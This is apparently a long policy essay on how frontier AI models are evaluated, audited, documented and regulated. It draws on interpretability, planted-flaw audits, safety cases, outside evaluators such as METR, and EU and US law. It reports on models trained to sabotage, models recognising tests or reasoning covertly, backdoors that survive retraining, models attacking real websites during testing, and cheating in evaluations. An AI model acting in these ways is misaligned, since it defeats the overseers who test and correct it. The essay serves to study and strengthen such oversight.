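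Prompts and tools make larger differences. Standing instructions are part of a model's input, so a certificate covering every possible input would still hold if they changed. But researchers can currently certify language models only for narrow sets of prompts, and those certificates would not hold under new instructions. Tools change what an output can do. Code that a chat window would only display as text becomes an action when a product runs it automatically.

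Any further training changes the weights and voids the proof. Developers also change the filters around a model. When Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks, a certificate for the whole product would have lapsed even though the model was the same. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive further training, so an update might invalidate the certificate and leave the backdoor working.

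### Extracting features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a trained model has learned, without requiring a proof about every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, argues that someone who understood a model's mechanism could predict its behaviour in new situations or under deliberate attack, where black-box methods give limited guarantees.

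As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers search these lists for features, which are patterns that correspond to concepts such as a programming language or a kind of virus. They cannot just assign one concept to each number. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, discusses the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more features than there are numbers in the list by letting the features overlap.

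A common way to separate them is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each list of activations, *a*, as a weighted sum of entries in a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the use of many patterns at once, so most *f* values are zero for any given token. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and name the pattern.

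A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an operation, such as keeping track of an open bracket. To find one, researchers switch off or replace parts of the model and observe which changes affect the output.

Both methods leave a lot unexplained. The weighted sum never reproduces the activations perfectly, and what it misses may matter. Some patterns have no clear meaning, and a name that fits the examples where a pattern is strongest may be wrong for the others. A model can also have several mechanisms for the same job, so switching one off may change nothing.

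Mechanistic explanations rarely come with proofs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses a solver to check whether a circuit explanation is correct, shows how far researchers can currently combine the two. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the only behaviour it verified was closing a quotation mark. The researchers had built and inserted the verified circuit themselves, and the model's original mechanisms for the task continued to operate beside it. The proof covers a declared set of prompts, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. This is very far from a proof that a model will not help with virology.

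Newer methods give up some rigour to produce usable readings. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in the middle of a model affect its later output, and uses this to list the concepts the model represents at that point. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that noisy data at some positions corrupted the average used to produce these readings. The paper's improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that produce poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but someone still has to decide which readings count as poor.

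*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction accurate. A good description must therefore carry information about the activations, but nothing in the training directly rewards it for being true or easy to understand. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked important ones by other methods.

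### Audits of models with planted flaws

Nobody knows what flaws an ordinary model has, so interpretability researchers cannot check their findings against a known answer. They can instead test a method by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The auditors' success rate measures how well the method works, and comparing auditors with different access to the model shows how much each kind of access helps.

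Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version of this exercise, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than those that could not. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which matters because that data can reveal the flaw and an outside auditor may never see it. The method requires the activations, so an auditor with only black-box access could not use it.

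Anthropic has also tested the full audit it performs before release. In January 2026, it reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its researchers had trained models to sabotage the company and that the audit can catch an overt saboteur. But a model that sabotaged only rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody was checking, would be much harder to catch.

These exercises probably make the methods look more reliable than they are. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training. The auditors also know that there is probably a flaw to find. The exercises can therefore expose an inadequate audit, but an audit that finds every planted flaw could still miss a natural one.

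The methods have already been useful in auditing a real product, Claude Opus 4.6. Before its release, the translated activations showed that the model sometimes represented the situation as a test without this appearing in its output. An auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases.

### The position at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts, but now prioritises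 work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding the causes of incidents.

Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitoring what a model writes will catch less, and developers will depend more on monitoring its activations.

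The change of priorities is sensible, but it means that regulators should not expect certification soon. The people with the best access to these models are mostly building better detectors, and detectors can fail. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its interpretability research, still introduces the subject by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### The case for quantitative guarantees

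Some researchers think developers should have to provide safety guarantees anyway, and build systems that make them possible. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. They think that above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to provide enough evidence to justify high confidence that a system is safe. They believe research could make such guarantees feasible, and that the resulting systems could compete with systems without them.

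The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

Electricity grids are one example of how this could work. One benchmark in the verification competition concerns networks that predict how a grid should operate, and its specification comes from physics. Power must balance at every junction, and no line may carry more than its limit. An operator could let an AI system of any size propose settings and have a separate program reject any that violated these limits. The AI system could remain a black box, because the proof would cover the small program that checks its settings.

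The proposal is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. A world model for biological weapons would have to predict what a stranger will do with an answer, which depends on that person's skill, equipment and intentions. A proof also depends on the accuracy of its world model. If a developer proves that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its world model is seriously wrong, it can only claim that the chance is below about 1%. Critics can reasonably object that requiring a guarantee would amount to banning general-purpose models if nobody could supply one. Supporters might accept such a ban for the most dangerous systems, since they think the burden of proof belongs with the developer.

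The objection that proofs about complicated systems take experts years has weakened, because AI models now find proofs of major theorems and write them in a form that a computer can check. Fortnow admits that in 2022 this seemed a long way off. Anthropic has reported that language models are making it feasible to verify ordinary software on a much larger scale. Such verification should help with the small programs that check a model's actions or keep it inside a test environment. Several of the incidents in the summer of 2026 began with faults in these environments. But verification does not help anyone define harmful assistance in mathematical terms.

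### Using internal evidence in an assessment now

Evidence from a model's internals is most useful for interpreting behavioural tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 trials but its activations indicate that it recognised most of them as tests, the developer should give the result less weight and try to build more convincing tests. Internal evidence can also help explain incidents such as Mythos 5's attack on real systems, where the model's written reasoning was an unreliable guide. Lindsey's team has worked on these investigations, which often depend on how the model represented its situation when it acted.

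Examining a model's internals currently adds less to a judgement about its capabilities. No published method can determine from the weights whether a model could troubleshoot a virus culture. White-box access still helps, mainly because it allows stronger tests of behaviour.

A developer can calculate the value of an audit if it knows how often the audit succeeds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a hidden harmful aim, and its audit catches 80% of models with such an aim and wrongly flags 5% of those without. A clean audit would reduce the 2% to about 0.4%, and an alarm would raise it to about 25%. An alarm would therefore justify a serious investigation, though it would still probably be false.

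However, researchers would have to measure the 80% detection rate on planted flaws. If the audit caught only 20% of natural flaws, a clean result would reduce the 2% to 1.7%. A developer that cites a clean internal audit in its risk assessment should therefore publish how many planted flaws the same audit found, how the researchers planted them, and how often the audit raised false alarms.

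## What developers must write down, and who checks it

Outsiders see very little of a developer's testing beyond what the developer writes about it, and the test records usually stay inside the company. A safety framework sets out in advance how the company will test its models and what it will do about the results. A model report records what happened with one model. A safety case is an argument, based on such results, that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

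### Safety frameworks and how they score

A useful safety framework lets an outsider predict how the company will respond to a worrying result. Stelling, Murray and colleagues looked for paired thresholds, one for risk and one for how well safeguards work, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). For example, a company might promise not to release a model that scores above 50% on a particular virology test until its filters stop 99% of paid attackers. The framework should also state how much risk the company accepts, explain why the safeguards keep risk below that level, name the person who decides, and commit the company to pause if the safeguards fall short.

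The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
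|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies' scores varied most on governance, probably because companies can borrow practices from other industries and most have not bothered. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail. The top score was lowest on analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of.

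These percentages are low partly because of the standard, which comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. The study scored what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. The scores date from 2025, and Anthropic has since changed its thresholds for biology and AI research, so its 34% is for a policy it no longer has.

Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". This vague wording matters more than the ranking because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can easily miss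 such revisions if the company doesn't list its changes.

Anthropic now lists changes to its policy in its periodic risk reports. That makes the changes visible, but does not stop the company from moving a threshold that has become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects leading developers to rewrite a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed it even if the model technically falls short. Mowshowitz thinks their recent decisions have been good, but would still rather they honoured thresholds as written, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss a result.

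### Model reports and test records

A model report should give readers enough information to reconstruct the developer's reasoning. For each test, they need to know which version of the model the developer used, whether the developer had removed its refusals, what tools and how many attempts the model had, how people score on the same task, and how the developer got from the results to its decision. Small omissions can make a result useless. As earlier examples showed, two scores on the same virology test may come from different sets of questions, and readers cannot tell how common incidents are from a list that omits the number of runs.

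Developers usually publish a model report when they release the model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's models together, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 edition discusses Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company does not plan to release it. The risk report covers events only up to July 15, a month before publication, which Mowshowitz considers a long delay at the current pace of development.

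Both kinds of report are summaries, so anyone checking them needs the records behind them. A good set includes every prompt and full transcript, the settings, the grader's verdicts, and the runs the developer discarded, with its reasons. It should also include the tested model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can replicate a test only if they can still use the same model after the developer has replaced it.

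Records also let a developer investigate questions it did not think of during testing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing. Anthropic did not learn that some had attacked real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. It could not have done that search if it had kept only the scores.

### A short safety case

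A safety case can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Suppose a developer wants to defend the claim that releasing a model to the public will not significantly raise the chance of a novice making a known pathogen. Anthropic no longer tries to show that its leading models lack this ability, so a case for a model like those would have to depend on safeguards. In outline, it might look like this:

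| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A. Filters block the requests that matter | Block rates in tests; results of a bounty programme | An attacker finds a bypass that the testers missed |
| B. The developer bans people who get past the filters before they learn much | Drills in which staff pose as attackers | An attacker spreads the requests over many accounts |
| C. The answers that still get through are too few to make a novice succeed | Trials of novices using the filtered product | The trials used an older, weaker model |
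| D. Nobody outside a small vetted group can use the model without filters | Security audits; a complete list of unfiltered access | A thief copies the weights, or the list is incomplete |

The block rate is weaker evidence for A than it looks. Suppose a novice needs 20 hazardous answers and the filters stop 90% of hazardous requests. If each request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of all 20 getting through would be 0.1^20, effectively zero. But a bypass that works once will probably work again. If 2% of determined attackers find one, about 2% will get all 20 answers. The developer should therefore spend more effort on measuring how hard bypasses are to find than on raising the block rate.

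D is the weakest part of the argument because nothing backs it up. An attacker who uses the public product has to defeat A, B and C. If each fails independently 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But an attacker with an unfiltered copy avoids all three. If there is a 5% chance that D is false, the main claim has about a 5% chance of failing, and better filters will barely reduce that chance.

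According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and downgraded the company's own safety verdict from February. Someone testing the public product during those months would have found the filters working. To discover the gap, a reviewer would have needed a list of every way to access the model, and a way to check that the list was complete.

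Anthropic has published full-length arguments of this kind about sabotage by its models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that an audit found none, and that the model was not capable enough to undermine the audit. The August risk report has a more elaborate structure. It divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that would appear in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear in only a few. For each, it estimates

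expected harm = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and it adds up the results. Mowshowitz accepts this as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

Most of the argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace in what they write. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these abilities, and according to Mowshowitz it concedes that many of the other claims would fail if the first one did. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from tests, and a model with covert capabilities might recognise that it was being tested. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the report's eight routes to catastrophe are sufficient, because a developer learns little about how it would cope with an unlisted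 danger by preparing for eight listed ones. Together the claims implied a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty.

The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, who raises the concern that Anthropic knows which measurements it will use and may unintentionally train its models to do well on them. This is a fair point, but a review by the developer's own model is not an independent check.

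### What outside evaluators can find

How well an outsider can check these documents depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find | What the evaluator may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Abilities that appear in answers; ways around the safeguards | Abilities that need further training to surface; gaps in the developer's own tests |
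| AL2 | Some internal values, such as the probability of each token; substantial information | Rare outputs; weak points that the developer's documents suggest | Abilities that only retraining would reveal |
| AL3 | White-box access, including the freedom to train the model further; comprehensive information | Dormant abilities; internal signs that the model recognises a test; errors in the developer's account | Flaws that no current method can detect |

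They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not define "appropriate" in practical detail.

Even AL1 can be informative if the developer cooperates. An evaluator who can query a version without refusals or filters learns far more about the model's abilities than one who tests the commercial product. The model's written reasoning can also help an evaluator tell whether the model cannot do a task or is declining to do it.

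Token probabilities, which come with AL2, make rare behaviour much easier to measure. If a model produces a particular harmful sentence once in a million answers, an evaluator who can only sample needs about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can get the figure in a single calculation by multiplying those of the sentence's tokens, though only for that exact sentence.

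Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access partly because it lets evaluators retrain a model to bring out dormant abilities. It also lets them calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Both methods reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the evaluator fails to find. Casper is also an author of the 2026 paper, which adds that access can reduce false positives too, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

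Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators this access. An evaluator who can train the model and inspect its filters will learn how to defeat those filters, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

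Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

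Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. An evaluator can run white-box tests through a controlled interface without holding the weights, and can read sensitive documents on the company's premises using a temporary account. Other industries already use such measures for audits and inspections. The measures take staff time, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models. The security objection is a good reason not to send the weights to an outside organisation, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access inside the company.

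### Time, pay and the right to publish

Evaluators often get little time to test a model. The research organisation Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. METR had ten business days with each of two Claude models in 2026. Evaluators with a few days mostly have to run tests they already have. With a month, they can design new tests for that model and fix those that go wrong.

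METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, during which Anthropic released two major models. An evaluation this long cannot precede every release unless releases slow down. It is better suited to checking how a company works, while shorter tests can be used for each model.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but it accepts free use of models. It has also had access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would be, but a developer could still make METR's other work harder by withdrawing access.

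Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture will test that principle. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in public confidence in the products it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

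Money alone will not quickly produce enough evaluators, because evaluators must know how tests of frontier models go wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Singer and colleagues concluded in *Trust but Verify* that California will have to strengthen its evaluation system. The report's contributors show how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Demand for evaluators is about to rise further, because six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

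Evaluators also need the right to publish unwelcome findings. The terms for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known that it existed.

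Anthropic's newer terms give evaluators more independence. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can no longer veto the conclusions of the METR team in its offices, which has access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic can still require METR to remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that it removed something and whether its findings depended on it.

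Some evaluators think even this requires too much trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a developer can choose whichever evaluator is easiest to please. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will always keep some evidence private.

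### METR's check on Anthropic's research claims

Anthropic's claims about AI research show how much these terms matter. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, defined as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

METR (2026) had already found problems in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was "very low", but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. The summary of the results also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests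 supported it, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also complained that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before being able to fully automate it.

That possibility had become the main issue by August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the next risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than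 "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, though the statement was not false. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

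On the same day, METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators began work at Anthropic on August 12 and finished on October 29, with a team equal to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staffing and AI use.

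METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |
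| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic's progress in one year would have taken almost two years at the earlier pace. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

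The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. That is less than a doubling. But METR measured from a period that began in March 2024, when developers were already using AI to write some code, whereas the threshold counts from the pace before AI assistance. Measured from there, the effect of AI would be larger. Reasonable people could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra's reading of METR's report and of Anthropic's policy was that it had, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

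Without outside access, nobody beyond Anthropic would have known that the private estimate was so close to two. The access also let METR include unreleased models in its calculation. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

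Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so the public could not check it. METR was able to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says it saw no bottlenecks that might slow further progress, but its analysis was redacted, so readers cannot judge this for themselves. Even the redacted material might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

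Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy here. If AI development is moving too fast to be safe, publishing the methods that accelerated it could make it faster still. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine the evidence without giving it to other developers.

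Five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it, and the filing cited "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. The safety consequences are the same either way, but this wording let Anthropic accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its models had crossed it by July. An outside evaluator can check an observed acceleration by recalculating it from company records, as METR did, but needs the company's internal forecasts to assess an expected one. Anthropic did show METR forecasts for a future model.

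## Duties now in law: the European Union, US states and South Korea

Safety frameworks, model reports and outside evaluations began as voluntary practices. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since made some of them compulsory. Of the five, only the EU has detailed guidance on how a developer should test. The three US states mostly require a developer to write its own rules, follow them and tell the truth about the results.

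| Jurisdiction | What the developer must assess | Standard | Who receives the results | Who can check them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | State-of-the-art testing; under the Code of Practice, risks must be acceptable | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | AI Office and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
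| California | Catastrophic risk | The developer's own framework | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Catastrophic risk | The developer's own framework | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Catastrophic risk | The developer's own framework | Public; state emergency agency | Yearly independent auditor; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
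| South Korea | Risks throughout the system's life | Details set by the science ministry | Science ministry | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |

New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027. Some of Illinois's begin the same day and the rest a year later.

### The EU's duty and the status of its Code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not name any test or passing score. Developers' testing is also less standardised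 than the article's wording implies, as shown by their different versions of the virology test.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* expands those few lines into a 40-page chapter on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the expert groups that drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider can instead show that it complies with the Act by other appropriate methods. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

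By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which must show that it complies by other means.

### What a signatory must test, and how well

Signatories must always assess four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity.

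A company can run quick automated tests during training, but it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. That assessment must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tests, because a fixed test measures only what its designers thought of. The results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

The Code is more specific about elicitation than any of the other regimes. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that tests underestimate the model or that the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's scenario, and must give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can train a model further, the testers should do so too.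 A company that considers only a lone novice can justify much weaker testing, so the choice of scenario partly determines how demanding the rule is.

Testing teams also need adequate time and access. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with each of two Claude models in 2026, half that minimum, although Anthropic may rely on other evaluators to meet the standard. Where appropriate, access should include the model's activations and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

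A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to an older one or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It has to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can proceed without an external evaluation, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. Evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions.

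After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

In the EU, a company must use its test results to decide whether to proceed with a model. Under the Code, its framework must divide each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one the model has not reached. The company must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It can develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin included. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary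 restrict or withdraw the model.

The requirement that tiers be measurable could be hard to meet with some current thresholds. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for example, has no number. Anthropic could point to its experts' ratings from 0 to 4, but the AI Office could reasonably ask which rating would be too high.

This arrangement gives a company a reason to take inconclusive tests seriously, because it must justify its claim that the risk is acceptable, and such tests do little to support that claim. The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, mistakes in similar past assessments, and later improvements in the model's abilities. However, the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. Two companies with the same uncertain result could choose different margins and reach opposite decisions, and the AI Office would have to show that one of the margins was inadequate.

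The Code does not require signatories to explain how their models work internally. It accepts behavioural evidence, but lists poor explainability as a possible source of risk. It mentions mathematical guarantees only as one safeguard a company might use. Under the Code, a company that hides a model's written reasoning from users may monitor that reasoning for signs of danger, and should tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well its safeguards work, such as the reasoning becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI has reported such a change in GPT-6 Astra.

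### The model report

The company sets out its case in a model report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. It can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. The AI Office therefore sees much more than the public, which gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

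The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable circumstances would make that explanation untrue. It covers every relevant test result, how the company elicited the model's abilities, how people score on the same tasks, and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. The company must also include any available reports from its external evaluators.

For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five are enough to show an official what the test looks like but not to check it. If the model cheated in 2% of attempts, five samples would have about a 10% chance of including an example of cheating (1 − 0.98^5). The AI Office can ask for more, and 150 samples would raise the chance to about 95%.

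A company has to update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident, a new tool or a better way of testing. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an update at least every six months. If a deliberate change to a model calls for an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

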